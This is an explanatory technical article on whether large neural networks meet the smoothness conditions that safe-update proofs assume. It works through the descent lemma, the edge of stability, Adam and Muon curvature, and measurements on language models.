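# Do large neural networks satisfy the smoothness that safe-update guarantees assume?

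## What smoothness means and how a proof of safe improvement uses it

A safe-update guarantee is a proof that a permitted update leaves a model no worse, or no less safe, than before. Developers often change models by further training or fine-tuning on new data, and testing each version from scratch is slow and never complete. A proof would let a developer check a model once and then make small updates with confidence. Many such proofs assume some form of smoothness, meaning that a small change in the model's parameters causes only a small, predictable change in the property the proof covers.

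### Weights, loss and the update

A neural network turns an input, such as a piece of text, into an output, such as a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of one). The output also depends on the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A large language model has billions of weights, and one setting of all of them is a point w in a space with billions of dimensions. The loss f(w) is a number that measures how badly the network does on its training data with weights w.

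The gradient ∇f(w) is a list of slopes, one for each weight, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent steps the other way:

w⁺ = w − η∇f(w)

Here w⁺ is the new setting and η, the learning rate, is a number that the developer picks. Sutherland (2024) points out in the lecture notes *Optimization* that the length of the step is η‖∇f(w)‖ (the bars mean the length of a vector), so the same η produces longer steps where f is steeper.

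The gradient gives the slope of the loss only at w. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, describes how fast that slope changes as w moves. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures of the loss along a set of perpendicular directions, and the largest is the sharpness. Curvature matters because the whole gradient step is based on the slope at its starting point.

### Continuity, Lipschitz continuity and L-smoothness

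A function is continuous if, for any tolerance however tight, small enough changes in the input keep the change in the output within it. That promises nothing about how small is small enough. Lipschitz continuity does. It requires a number K such that, for all x and y,

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ K‖x − y‖

The smallest K that works is the Lipschitz constant: the largest ratio of change in output to change in input. L-smoothness puts the same requirement on the gradient:

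‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖

If the function has second derivatives, this is equivalent to every eigenvalue of the Hessian lying between −L and L everywhere. Mathematicians usually use "smooth" differently, to mean that a function has derivatives of every order. The function x⁴ is smooth in that sense, but its curvature, 12x², exceeds any fixed L when x is large enough.

Three simple functions show how the conditions differ.

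- x² has slope 2x, which grows without limit, so it is not Lipschitz on the whole line. Its curvature is 2 everywhere, so it is L-smooth with L = 2.
- The absolute value |x| has slope −1 or +1, so it is Lipschitz with constant 1. It is not L-smooth for any L. Between −0.001 and 0.001 the slope changes by 2 over a distance of 0.002, a ratio of 1,000, and closer points give larger ratios still.
- A step function, 0 below zero and 1 from zero upwards, is neither. It is not even continuous.

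The step function is the difficult case for anyone trying to establish safety by measurement. Its slope and curvature are zero everywhere except at the jump, so derivatives measured just before the jump give no warning of it.

### The descent lemma

The descent lemma is the simplest proof that an update improves a model, and later proofs reuse its pattern. Suppose f is L-smooth. Walk in a straight line from w to some other point w′. A fraction α of the way along, the gradient differs from the gradient at w by at most Lα‖w′ − w‖. Adding up these differences over the whole walk brings in the integral of α from 0 to 1, which is ½, and the result is a ceiling on the loss:

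f(w′) ≤ f(w) + ⟨∇f(w), w′ − w⟩ + (L/2)‖w′ − w‖²

The angle brackets stand for the dot product. The first two terms on the right are the straight-line prediction from the slope at w, and the last is the largest error that curvature can cause in that prediction.

Now let w′ be the gradient-descent point w⁺, so that w′ − w = −η∇f(w). The dot product becomes −η‖∇f(w)‖², and the curvature term becomes (Lη²/2)‖∇f(w)‖². Collecting them gives

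f(w⁺) ≤ f(w) − η(1 − ηL/2)‖∇f(w)‖²

The bracket is positive exactly when η < 2/L, so every step with a learning rate below 2/L lowers the loss unless the gradient is zero.

The function 5x² makes the threshold visible. Its slope is 10x and its curvature is 10, so 2/L = 0.2. One update replaces x by x − 10ηx, which is (1 − 10η)x. Starting from x = 1:

| Learning rate | x is multiplied by | x after 1, 2 and 3 steps | Loss at the start and after 1, 2 and 3 steps |
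|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | −0.9 | −0.9, 0.81, −0.729 | 5, 4.05, 3.28, 2.66 |
| 0.20 | −1 | −1, 1, −1 | 5, 5, 5, 5 |
| 0.21 | −1.1 | −1.1, 1.21, −1.331 | 5, 6.05, 7.32, 8.86 |

At a learning rate of 0.19, each step overshoots the minimum but ends a little closer to it than before. At 0.21, each step ends a little further away, and after fifty steps x is about 117. For the first step at 0.19, the lemma guarantees a drop of at least 0.19 × (1 − 0.95) × 100 = 0.95. The actual drop is also 0.95, so the bound is exact for this function.

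When there is more than one weight, the direction with the highest curvature limits the learning rate. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, run the same test on a quadratic bowl with curvature 20 in one direction and 1 in the other. The threshold is 2/20 = 0.1. At a learning rate of 0.09, both directions converge. At 0.11, the low-curvature direction still converges, but the high-curvature direction diverges, and so does the loss.

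The threshold 2/L is a true boundary for quadratics. Chen, Peng and colleagues stress in *On the Unstable Convergence Regime of Gradient Descent* that it is only a sufficient condition for other functions. A step with η above 2/L may still lower the loss, but the lemma doesn't cover such steps. Neural networks do train in this range, at what researchers call the edge of stability.

A second kind of proof needs only Lipschitz continuity. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) gives a simple version for a controller that steers past obstacles. Suppose the checked controller stays at least a distance m from every obstacle in a fixed set of scenarios, and its path, as a function of its weights, has Lipschitz constant L. If the weights then change by less than m/L, the path shifts by less than m, so the new controller also misses every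 obstacle in those scenarios. With a margin of half a metre and L equal to 10 metres per unit of weight change, the proof covers weight changes smaller than 0.05.

The descent lemma uses bounded curvature to guarantee improvement, while the margin argument uses bounded slope to guarantee only that an update won't cross a set threshold. Policy-improvement bounds in reinforcement learning extend the idea behind the descent lemma, and certified regions, such as those computed in *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025), extend the margin argument.

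### Smooth in what?

"The network is smooth" is an incomplete sentence, because at least six different functions may be meant.

| Function | What varies | What responds | What smoothness would rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output as a function of input | The prompt | Token probabilities | A trivial rewording that flips the answer |
| Output as a function of weights | The weights | Token probabilities | A small update that changes what the model writes |
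| Loss as a function of weights | The weights | Training loss | A gradient step that overshoots |
| Expected reward as a function of the policy | Probabilities of actions | Average reward | A nearly identical policy that earns far less |
| Safety score as a function of weights | The weights | For example, the share of harmful requests refused | A small update that removes refusals |
| Ability as a function of training time or scale | Training steps, or model size | A test score | An ability that appears between two checks |

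A bound on one of these rarely carries over to another. For example, a network with weights v = 1,000 and w = 0.001 and output v·w·x has a Lipschitz constant of 1 in its input, because the output equals x. But adding 0.001 to w doubles the output. A certificate that small changes to the prompt are harmless would hold for this network, but it wouldn't help judge whether a weight update is safe.

The loss has the same problem. Squared error is smooth as a function of the network's prediction, with curvature 2 everywhere, but not necessarily as a function of the weights. Sutherland works through the example of a two-layer network v·σ(Wx), where σ is the activation, the nonlinear function that each unit applies. Part of the Hessian of its squared error is 2σ(Wx)σ(Wx)ᵀ. With common choices of σ, this term grows as W grows, and squared error does nothing to prevent that.

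Even when a model's probabilities change smoothly, its text can change abruptly. Under greedy decoding a model always emits its most probable token, so when two candidates are nearly tied, a tiny change in their probabilities can switch which one it emits, and everything written afterwards may differ. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured this effect without changing the weights. They ran four models with greedy decoding on twelve combinations of graphics-card type, card count and batch size, which alter the order of additions and hence the rounding. In one case the top candidates were "know" at 49.75% and "have" at 43.91% on one run, but 46.64% and 46.65% on another, and the two runs produced different text from that point. For a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in a common 16-bit number format, accuracy on the AIME'24 mathematics competition had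 a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the twelve set-ups, or roughly three of the competition's 30 problems. In 32-bit arithmetic the variation disappeared for that model and test.

Safety scores computed from greedy outputs can also jump after a small weight change. Suppose a model opens its reply to a harmful request with a refusal 50.1% of the time and with compliance 49.9% of the time, and an update swaps the two figures. With sampled replies, the refusal rate on that prompt falls by 0.2 points. With greedy replies, it falls from 100% to 0. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* that the unsafe rate under sampling varies smoothly with the weights when the token probabilities do, while greedy outputs jump. They scored the same saved models twice on 200 harmful prompts, with one greedy reply per prompt.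 In the first run, a fine-tuned model scored 3 points less safe than the model it started from, and in the second it scored 5.5 points safer. The comparison had shifted by 8.5 points with no change in the weights, and they switched to eight sampled replies per prompt.

Expected reward, by contrast, can be smoother than the functions it is built from. A policy is a model viewed as a rule that assigns probabilities to actions or tokens. The proofs repeatedly use two measures of the distance between policies. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any one event. If one policy refuses a request with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.7, and each otherwise complies, the distance is 0.2. The KL divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x)), is the average log of the probability ratio p(x)/q(x) over outcomes x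 drawn from p. It is zero only when p and q are the same, and it depends on their order. For the two refusal policies, it is 0.116 when p is the policy that refuses with probability 0.9, and 0.154 when p is the other.

If a policy makes a single choice and the reward lies between 0 and 1, the expected reward cannot change by more than the total variation distance between the old and new policies. Even a pass/fail reward, which is a step function, gives an expected reward that varies gently with the policy's probabilities. Pinsker's inequality caps the total variation distance at √(KL/2). In the refusal example, this cap is 0.24 and the true distance is 0.2.

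Latif and colleagues apply this to safety. If the average KL divergence between a tuned model and its starting point is at most κ, the unsafe rate changes by at most √(κ/2), so a divergence of 0.02 allows a change of up to 10 percentage points. The bound limits improvement as much as harm, and it holds only for the prompts used to measure the divergence. Their training prompts included a safety instruction that their test prompts left out, so a small divergence during training did not limit the change in the unsafe rate on the tests. The bound also doesn't limit how far the policy moves when the weights change, which depends on a separate function with its own constant.

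Unlike the others, smoothness of ability over training time or model size is only loosely tied to smoothness in the weights. Smoothness in the weights limits the effect of one short step, but thousands of steps between two evaluations can add up to a large change even if each stays within the limit. The link is weaker still for model size. A larger model has a different number of weights, so small updates to the smaller model can't produce it, and a constant that describes one model's weight space doesn't apply to the comparison.

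### Global, local and along the path

The definitions above require one constant to hold for all possible weights, and even very small networks fail to satisfy them. *Global Convergence and Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) describes a recurrent network with two trainable weights, W₁ and W₂, that applies W₁ three times as it reads a short sequence. Its prediction depends on W₁³W₂, so parts of the gradient grow like W₁² and W₁³, and no single L works for all weights. Adding layers has the same effect as reusing a weight, because a deep network also multiplies the weights of its layers together.

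A milder version requires one constant for each level set, the set of all weights whose loss is no higher than a given value. According to Patel and Varner (2024), in *Recent Advances in Non-convex Smoothness Conditions*, the difference used to get little attention because popular optimization methods forced the loss down at every step and so could not leave the level set where they started. The difference matters for most deep-learning methods because they do not force the loss down at every step.

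Local smoothness requires only that each point have a neighbourhood with its own finite smoothness constant. Of the conditions Patel and Varner compare, it is the only one that the gradient satisfies for the deep linear networks they study (networks with no nonlinear activation). But on specially constructed functions that are only locally smooth, standard methods can move ever further from the best value while the gradient never approaches zero.

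The derivation of the descent lemma uses the gradient only on the segment between w and w⁺, so it does not require smoothness over the whole space. In *Directional Smoothness and Gradient Methods*, Mishkin, Khaled and colleagues (2024) replace L with a number M(w, w⁺) that depends only on the function along that segment, and they obtain the same inequality with M in place of L. The loss falls if η < 2/M. This requirement is far weaker than global smoothness, but it is circular because M depends on w⁺, which depends on η. Finding a suitable η in advance means solving a nonlinear equation, which they judge usually impractical for general functions.

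Measuring curvature at the two ends of a step doesn't tell us the curvature between them. For example, a gradient step on |x| from x = 0.1 with learning rate 0.3 ends at x = −0.2. The loss doubles, even though the curvature is zero at both points.

### A finite constant and a useful one

If a network's activations and loss function are smooth, the loss has a finite smoothness constant L on any bounded set of weights. GELU, used in many transformers, is one such activation. The network combines sums, products and smooth functions, so the entries of the loss's Hessian vary continuously with the weights. The Hessian's largest absolute eigenvalue therefore has a maximum on any closed ball containing the set, and that maximum serves as L. *SAD Neural Networks* (2025) contains a formal version of this argument that gives local smoothness for any finite training set.

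The descent lemma does not apply to networks that use the common ReLU activation, which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise, and so has a kink at zero. *Why Smooth Stability Assumptions Fail for ReLU Learning* (2025) proves for a single unit that parameter settings on either side of the kink can have gradients that differ by a fixed amount, however close together the settings are, so no finite smoothness constant L holds across the kink. The loss itself does not jump there, so the margin argument still holds.

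Sparse mixture-of-experts models, which underlie many of the largest current systems, are even less smooth. They send each token to the few sub-networks, or experts, that a gate scores highest. When two experts tie for the last place, an arbitrarily small change in the gate's weights can swap one for the other. Ghosh, Nguyen and Rinaldo (2026), in *Sparsity Saves Compute, Not Samples*, note that the selection is discontinuous in those weights even when the gate's scores and the experts are each Lipschitz. Away from ties, small enough changes in the weights leave the selection unchanged. Exact ties are vanishingly rare, but *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) proves that an input drifting at random reaches one in finite time with probability 1. That result concerns inputs, and drifting weights would need a separate proof.

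Even where a smoothness constant exists, it may be too large to permit the steps that training takes. One example is a network with two weights, v and w, and loss (vw − 1)². The settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function and have zero loss, but the sharpness is 4 at the first and about 200 at the second. If v and w may range from −10 to 10, the maximum sharpness is 602, at the corner (10, −10). A developer who relied on that figure would keep the learning rate below 0.0033. Near (1, 1), a rate just under 0.5 would work, so training there would be about 150 times slower than necessary.

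Using a local measurement instead is faster, but the measurement can become outdated as training proceeds. When Cohen and colleagues trained an image classifier with extremely small steps, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. The estimate of 2/L based on local sharpness therefore fell from 0.32 to 0.0009.

The margin argument has both problems. Scrivens tried it on GPT-2, a small language model, by adding 147,456 trainable weights and defining "safe" as a perplexity (a measure of how poorly the model predicts text) below twice its starting value. The margin was 16.31. Scrivens estimated the Lipschitz constant by multiplying the steepest change seen along 100 random directions by a safety factor of five, which gave 0.168. Dividing the margin by this constant gives a radius of about 97, but Scrivens capped it at 2.53, half the length of the weight vector. All 50 random changes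 inside the capped radius were safe, and 8 of 100 outside it were not. If any of those eight lay closer than 97, then 0.168 was too low a bound for the wider region, and the cap, rather than the constant, kept the radius small enough to be safe.

Scrivens calls the guarantee conditional for this reason, proves that a valid constant exists for transformers of this type, and leaves computing a usable one at that scale as an open problem. Random probing is a poor substitute for computing the constant, because in 147,456 dimensions a random direction typically has only about 1/384 of its length along any particular steep direction. As a result, 100 random probes can easily miss a slope that gradient descent, which follows steep directions, would find on its first step.

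## Curvature during training and the edge of stability

The descent lemma guarantees that every gradient step lowers the loss if the learning rate η is below 2/L, where L is an upper bound on the curvature along the step. Researchers can check part of that condition by measuring the sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, while a network trains. Under plain gradient descent at ordinary learning rates, sharpness usually rises to about 2/η and stays near that value, where the lemma no longer guarantees that the loss will fall.

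### Where the limit of 2/η comes from

In the previous section's example, each gradient step on 5x² multiplied x by 1 − 10η. On any quadratic in one weight with curvature λ, a step multiplies the weight's displacement from the minimum by 1 − ηλ. The weight gets closer to the minimum only if this factor is between −1 and 1. If the curvature is above 2/η, the factor is below −1 and each step moves the weight farther away.

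With many weights, each eigenvector of the Hessian has its own factor 1 − ηλ, where λ is its eigenvalue, so the largest eigenvalue reaches the limit first. A negative eigenvalue gives a factor of 1 + η|λ|, which exceeds 1 at any learning rate.

Near the current weights, a network's loss can be approximated by a quadratic with the same value, slope and curvature. If the sharpness is above 2/η, gradient descent on that quadratic diverges. Experiments are needed to find out what gradient descent does on the real loss, which isn't quadratic.

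### Full-batch gradient descent reaches the limit and stays there

Cohen and colleagues ran that experiment in 2021, computing every gradient on the whole training set to remove sampling noise. In their main example, a network with two hidden layers of 200 units learned to classify 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. At a very low learning rate of 2/600, the sharpness rose for most of the run without reaching the limit of 600. They call this rise "progressive sharpening."

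At a learning rate of 0.01 the limit is 200, and the sharpness reached it. The weights then began to oscillate along the steepest direction, further at each step, as the quadratic calculation predicts. For roughly 200 steps the oscillation was too small to stop the loss from falling, so the instability wasn't visible in the loss. After that the loss spiked, but gradient descent didn't diverge. The loss rose on some steps but fell overall, while the sharpness stayed at or just above 200. This regime is called the edge of stability. The next section covers self-stabilization, the mechanism that prevents divergence.

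The pattern held for eleven small image classifiers with various activations, under both squared error and cross-entropy (the usual classification loss, which penalizes low probability on the right answer). It also held for a small transformer on a language task and for standard image networks on the full CIFAR-10. Under cross-entropy, however, the sharpness tends to drop late in training, once the network assigns high probability to one answer on most examples. Shallow networks and easy tasks also produce less sharpening.

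*Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* (Yoo, Song and Yun, 2025) found that sharpening is stronger with more training data, more layers and larger batches, and also with a smaller learning rate when batches are small. Large models have moved toward more data, more layers and larger batches, although the experiments used small networks. The effect of width is less clear. Cohen and colleagues saw less sharpening in wider networks under cross-entropy, but Yoo and colleagues did not find that trend under squared error.

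A developer can avoid the edge by taking small enough steps, but training then takes longer. For the image classifier whose sharpness peaked at 2,227.6, training at a learning rate that stays below the limit throughout would take at least 16,622 steps, about 50 times more than the 329 steps it took at a rate of 0.16. Cohen and colleagues also tried resetting the rate at every step to 1 divided by the current sharpness. The loss then fell on every step, but a fixed rate of 1 divided by the initial sharpness trained the network faster, even though it often raised the loss.

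At the edge of stability, the descent lemma's premise is false, not just hard to verify. If the sharpness at the current weights exceeds 2/η, then so does any valid smoothness constant L for a region containing those weights. Using a local constant instead of a global one therefore doesn't help.

### Adam moves the limit to a rescaled curvature

Developers train most language models with Adam or a close relative, not plain gradient descent. Adam keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient and divides that weight's step by the square root of the average. Weights with large recent gradients therefore take smaller steps relative to their gradients. If P is the diagonal matrix of these divisors and H is the Hessian, the relevant curvature is that of P^(−1/2) H P^(−1/2), whose largest eigenvalue is called the preconditioned sharpness.

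Adam also averages recent gradients, and its momentum setting β₁ controls how much weight older gradients get. The averaging raises the limit to (2 + 2β₁)/((1 − β₁)η). At the common setting β₁ = 0.9, that is 38/η, or 19 times the limit for plain gradient descent. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) suggests that the higher limit and the rescaling together may explain why Adam is so forgiving.

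This calculation requires P to stay fixed, but Adam changes it at every step. Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*, found that the fixed-P limit still describes Adam in full-batch training. The preconditioned sharpness settled at about 38/η across learning rates and network types, and for seven related optimizers it settled near their own limits. At extremely low learning rates, Adam's preconditioned sharpness sometimes stayed below the limit.

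The raw sharpness, however, kept rising. At low learning rates, training went through a repeating cycle. Preconditioned sharpness crossed the limit, the weights began to oscillate, and the oscillation produced large gradients, which increased the divisors in P. The larger divisors shrank the steps and brought the preconditioned sharpness back under the limit, so the raw sharpness could grow again. At higher rates, the weights moved to a flatter region instead. For a given training speed, Adam ended at much sharper points than gradient descent with momentum.

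Adam's learning rate does not bound the smoothness constant L in the original weights. It limits curvature only in rescaled coordinates, and Adam updates the scale with every batch of gradients. A descent proof for Adam therefore has to control both the loss and the scale, because otherwise it has no smoothness constant to use.

### Measuring curvature in a 7-billion-parameter model

Finding the top eigenvalue of a large model's Hessian can take hundreds of matrix–vector products, and fast attention code often lacks the second derivatives these require. In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) avoid the Hessian by trying steps of different lengths along the update direction the optimizer has just computed. The search doubles or halves the learning rate until the loss crosses its current value, then bisects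 the interval until its two ends differ by less than a sixteenth. This estimates the critical learning rate η_c, the smallest rate at which the step would raise the loss. Critical sharpness is 2/η_c, and an estimate takes five or six forward passes.

For gradient descent on a quadratic loss, critical sharpness is an average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, each weighted by the squared component of the gradient along its eigenvector. This average can't exceed the sharpness, and it may be far lower if the gradient points mostly along flat directions.

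The function 50x² + ½y² has curvature 100 along x and 1 along y, so its stability limit is 2/100 = 0.02. At x = 0.003 and y = 1 the gradient is (0.3, 1), and the critical sharpness is (0.09 × 100 + 1 × 1)/1.09, or about 9.2. The critical learning rate is therefore 0.218, and the search would approve a rate of 0.1. Two steps at that rate give:

| | Loss from x | Loss from y | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
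| Start | 0.0005 | 0.5 | 0.5005 |
| After 1 step | 0.036 | 0.405 | 0.441 |
| After 2 steps | 2.95 | 0.328 | 3.28 |

The first step lowers the loss but multiplies x by −9, and the second step raises the loss more than sevenfold. A new search after the first step would give a critical rate of 0.022 and rule out the second step. The method is a sound check on a single step along one direction if the developer repeats it before each step, but it doesn't estimate L.

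A small image classifier showed a similar pattern. During full-batch training, its Hessian sharpness rose gradually, while its critical sharpness stayed nearly flat and then jumped to the limit. Critical sharpness takes less compute to measure, but it gave a later warning. With smaller batches, the two measures rose together.

On transformers of about 100 million parameters, Kalra and colleagues could measure both preconditioned sharpness and critical sharpness. They used AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step. Weight decay of strength γ changes the 2/η in the limit to 2/η − γ, a tiny difference at typical settings. The preconditioned sharpness fell as the learning rate rose during warmup, stayed at the limit while the rate was constant, and rose again as the rate decayed. Critical sharpness followed the same course a little below the limit.

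They then applied the line search to published checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model. Pre-training covered 4 trillion tokens, with the learning rate warming up for 2,000 steps and then decaying slowly. Mid-training, a shorter stage on a selected mixture of data, covered 50 billion tokens while the learning rate fell to zero. Critical sharpness dropped quickly at the start of pre-training, then rose for the rest of pre-training and throughout mid-training.

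This is good evidence of progressive sharpening in a realistic model, but weaker evidence that the model trained at the edge. The researchers used batches about 60 times smaller than the original ones, which shifts the limit. They also lacked the original optimizer state, so they rebuilt Adam's averages over 100 steps with the weights frozen, then averaged the measurement over the next 100. The upward trend is still visible despite these choices, but the measurements don't show how far the real learning rate was from the real limit.

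The same line search can also test for side effects. Kalra and colleagues computed the update from one loss and measured the learning rate at which it would start to raise another. For a 7B checkpoint about to train mostly on mathematics, the original pre-training loss was the most easily raised, with a relative critical sharpness about ten times that of the other tasks. Mixing pre-training data back in lowered this sharpness, and when that data made up about 0.7 of the mix, no single task limited the learning rate much more than the others. In training runs of 1 billion tokens, a share of about 0.6 gave the best balance between gains on mathematics and retained general knowledge. A developer could use a safety loss as the second loss, although the result would again apply only to one step in one direction.

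### Mini-batches change what has to stay below the limit

Most training estimates each gradient from a mini-batch, a small random sample of the data. Cohen and colleagues found that the full-batch sharpness then needn't settle at any fixed value, and that smaller batches and larger learning rates both lead to flatter regions. Their Adam experiments showed the same effect of batch size in an image network trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The preconditioned sharpness stayed below 38/η, and was further below it with smaller batches.

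Because curvature varies between batches, minibatch training can be unstable at a learning rate that is stable for full-batch training. Take a single weight whose curvature is 1 on half the batches and 19 on the other half. The average curvature is 10, so the full-batch limit on the learning rate is 0.2. Each step multiplies the weight's displacement from the minimum by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the batch's curvature. At a rate of 0.15, this factor is 0.85 on half the batches and −1.85 on the other half. The factors average −0.5, which is stable for full-batch training, but their squares average 2.07, so the expected squared distance from the minimum roughly doubles at each step. It shrinks only if the rate is below about 0.11.

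In *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, Andreyev and Beneventano (2024) propose measuring batch sharpness, the average curvature of a batch's loss along that batch's own gradient. They find that batch sharpness settles at 2/η when full-batch sharpness does not. A developer who measured curvature on the full training set could therefore find it well below 2/η while the actual updates were at the stability limit.

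### The edge in language-model pre-training

Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) give the most extensive test on language models in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* They examined over 3,000 checkpoints from more than 100 training runs of models with 43 million to 787 million parameters. They simulated training on the local quadratic approximation of the loss instead of comparing one eigenvalue with one formula.

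The experiment replaced each batch's loss with the quadratic that matches its value, gradient and Hessian at a checkpoint. It then froze Adam's divisors and ran the optimizer on these quadratics at a range of learning rates around the one used in training, with the same sequence of batches each time. The lowest rate at which the simulated weights diverged from the checkpoint is the estimate of the critical learning rate. Training is at the edge of stability if this estimate is close to the learning rate used in training.

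The simulation diverged at every learning rate because the Hessian had negative eigenvalues. Along the eigenvector of a negative eigenvalue λ, each step at learning rate η multiplies the displacement by 1 + η|λ|. If η|λ| is 0.01, a displacement grows about 21,000-fold in 1,000 steps, and at half the learning rate the same growth takes about 2,000 steps. Real training, however, remained stable at these checkpoints. After warmup, the most negative eigenvalue was at most a tenth as large in magnitude as the most positive one. Cai and colleagues found this condition, which they call the edge of convexity, throughout pre-training.

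Negative curvature doesn't invalidate the descent lemma, because the loss falls faster along a negatively curved direction than the slope alone predicts. In the local quadratic model, the loss falls without limit along that direction. But the model fails to predict where the weights will be after many steps, and a proof that uses it to show that the weights stay inside a checked region would need that prediction.

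To isolate the other kind of instability, they added a quadratic penalty just strong enough to cancel the most negative curvature, then repeated the simulation. At many checkpoints, the critical learning rate was now close to the one used in training. In one run, the simulated weights stayed near the checkpoint at 0.8 and 1.0 times the training learning rate and diverged at 1.2 times.

The edge of stability appeared in many settings but not all. With small batches, the simulation stayed bounded at every learning rate tested after the early phase of training. The batch size at which the edge appeared varied by dataset, and it tended to be larger for datasets where large batches still trained efficiently. Learning rate, weight decay and an Adam setting also changed with batch size, so batch size alone may not explain the difference.

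Lowering the learning rate also moved training away from the edge. After a moderate drop, the critical rate sometimes fell back towards the new learning rate and training returned to the edge, but after a large enough drop the critical rate stayed well above the learning rate for the rest of the run. At very high learning rates, training went past the edge. With a peak rate of 0.04, the critical rate was on average about a tenth of the rate in use, and the final loss was worse than at lower rates.

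These exceptions matter for fine-tuning, which often uses a much lower learning rate than pre-training. The local quadratic approximation may describe such runs well, at least along directions of positive curvature. Even then, the full loss may not fall at every step, because a mini-batch gradient can point the wrong way.

### Muon separates three signs of the edge

Muon, a newer optimizer that developers increasingly use for language models, updates each weight matrix as a unit. It keeps the directions in the gradient matrix but makes their strengths, the nonzero singular values, roughly equal. The size of the gradient then doesn't affect the size of the step, so neither sharpness nor Adam's version of it is the right measure of curvature for Muon.

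For gradient descent on a one-weight quadratic, three conditions coincide at the stability limit: curvature equals 2/η, a step leaves the loss unchanged, and each step exactly reverses the one before. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining*, show that these conditions no longer coincide under Muon. Their experiments used models of 22 million to 1 billion parameters, mostly without momentum.

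Their first quantity, generalized sharpness, is the greatest curvature over all the matrix directions that Muon could choose, divided by a measure of gradient size. In their 130-million-parameter runs it still approached 2/η. The curvature along the steps that Muon actually took was much lower. It hovered near 2ρ/η, the value at which the expected change in loss from one step is zero. Here ρ is the share of the full gradient's predicted descent that a batch's direction preserves. Successive steps were far from reversing each other. The median cosine between them was between −0.05 and −0.03, where −1 would be an exact reversal. In a run with momentum it was 0.71.

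The loss fell over thousands of steps, even though the average step barely changed it. Chen and colleagues also doubled the learning rate partway through training in the 22-million-parameter and 130-million-parameter models. The higher rate at first raised the expected loss after each step, so a rule that accepted only loss-lowering updates would have rejected the change. Yet both runs finished with a lower validation loss (the loss on data held out from training) than the runs that kept the original rate.

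### Sharpness depends on how the weights are scaled

As the previous section's two-weight network showed, two settings that compute the same function can differ greatly in sharpness. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh et al., 2017) proves a general version for ReLU networks. Multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number α and dividing the next layer's by α leaves the network's output unchanged for every input, because scaling a ReLU's input by a positive number scales its output by the same number. But this rescaling divides the curvature within the first layer's weights by α² and multiplies the curvature within the second layer's by α², a factor of 10,000 when α = 100. At any minimum where the Hessian isn't zero, some choice of α makes the sharpness arbitrarily large.

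Dinh and colleagues argued against the idea that flat minima explain why networks do well on new data. If identical functions can be flat or sharp, flatness alone can't explain this. Their argument is weaker against sharpness as a measure of training stability. As *Flatness is a False Friend* (2020) points out, the same rescaling also changes the gradient, so the objection would apply equally to gradient-based training. Gradient descent behaves differently at the two settings, and a learning rate that works at one may make it diverge at the other. For this reason, *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima* (2024) keeps the ordinary definition of sharpness as the most relevant one for studying optimization, though it also proves that sharpness can be arbitrarily high if one layer's weights are small enough.

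Adam reduces the dependence but doesn't remove it. Under the same rescaling, the second layer's gradients grow by a factor of α, and so do the values Adam divides them by (ignoring the small constant it adds to prevent division by zero). The preconditioned curvature in that layer therefore grows by a factor of α instead of α², or 100 instead of 10,000 when α = 100.

A measured sharpness used as the L in a proof applies only to the weights, coordinates and optimizer it was measured with. It doesn't carry over to another network, or even to a rescaled copy of the same one. Rescaling is also another reason why no finite L covers the whole weight space, because the rescaled copies of a single minimum can have arbitrarily high curvature. A proof must therefore restrict the weights to a region and show that training stays inside it.

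Low sharpness is also poor evidence that a model's behaviour is stable. It limits how fast the slope of the training loss changes per unit of weight movement, but a developer worried about safety wants to know how much the outputs change. KL divergence between the old and new output distributions is a better measure of this because it does not depend on how the weights are scaled.

### The learning rate helps set the curvature

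The descent lemma takes the loss's maximum curvature, L, as given, and the developer picks a learning rate to suit it. At the edge of stability, the learning rate also strongly influences the curvature. Cohen and colleagues let a network settle at a sharpness of 200 and then cut the rate from 2/200 to 2/300. The sharpness started to rise at once and stopped near 300. Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, halved the rate when training reached the edge, and the sharpness climbed to the new limit, twice the old one. If a developer lowers the rate to gain a safety margin, further training may therefore raise the sharpness until the margin is gone.

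Raising the learning rate can push curvature down. In the translation transformers that Cohen and colleagues trained with Adam, the preconditioned sharpness fell along with the stability limit over a 40,000-step warmup. This adjustment isn't guaranteed, as one of the two designs became unstable late in the warmup and its training failed. In the 130-million-parameter Muon model, doubling the rate put the curvature along the update 88% above its break-even value, but after 1,000 more steps it was within 1% of that value.

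This influence has limits. Lee and Lee (2026) measured them in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* by training small image classifiers for 200,000 steps with ten optimizers, at learning rates from 10⁻⁷ upwards. The final sharpness was inversely proportional to the learning rate only at high rates. In a middle range sharpness rose, and at the lowest rates it fell below its starting value, in both cases almost regardless of the optimizer. Progressive sharpening is therefore not inevitable. But the runs at low rates followed nearly the same path at different speeds, so a slow run may end with low sharpness only because it hasn't gone far along that path.

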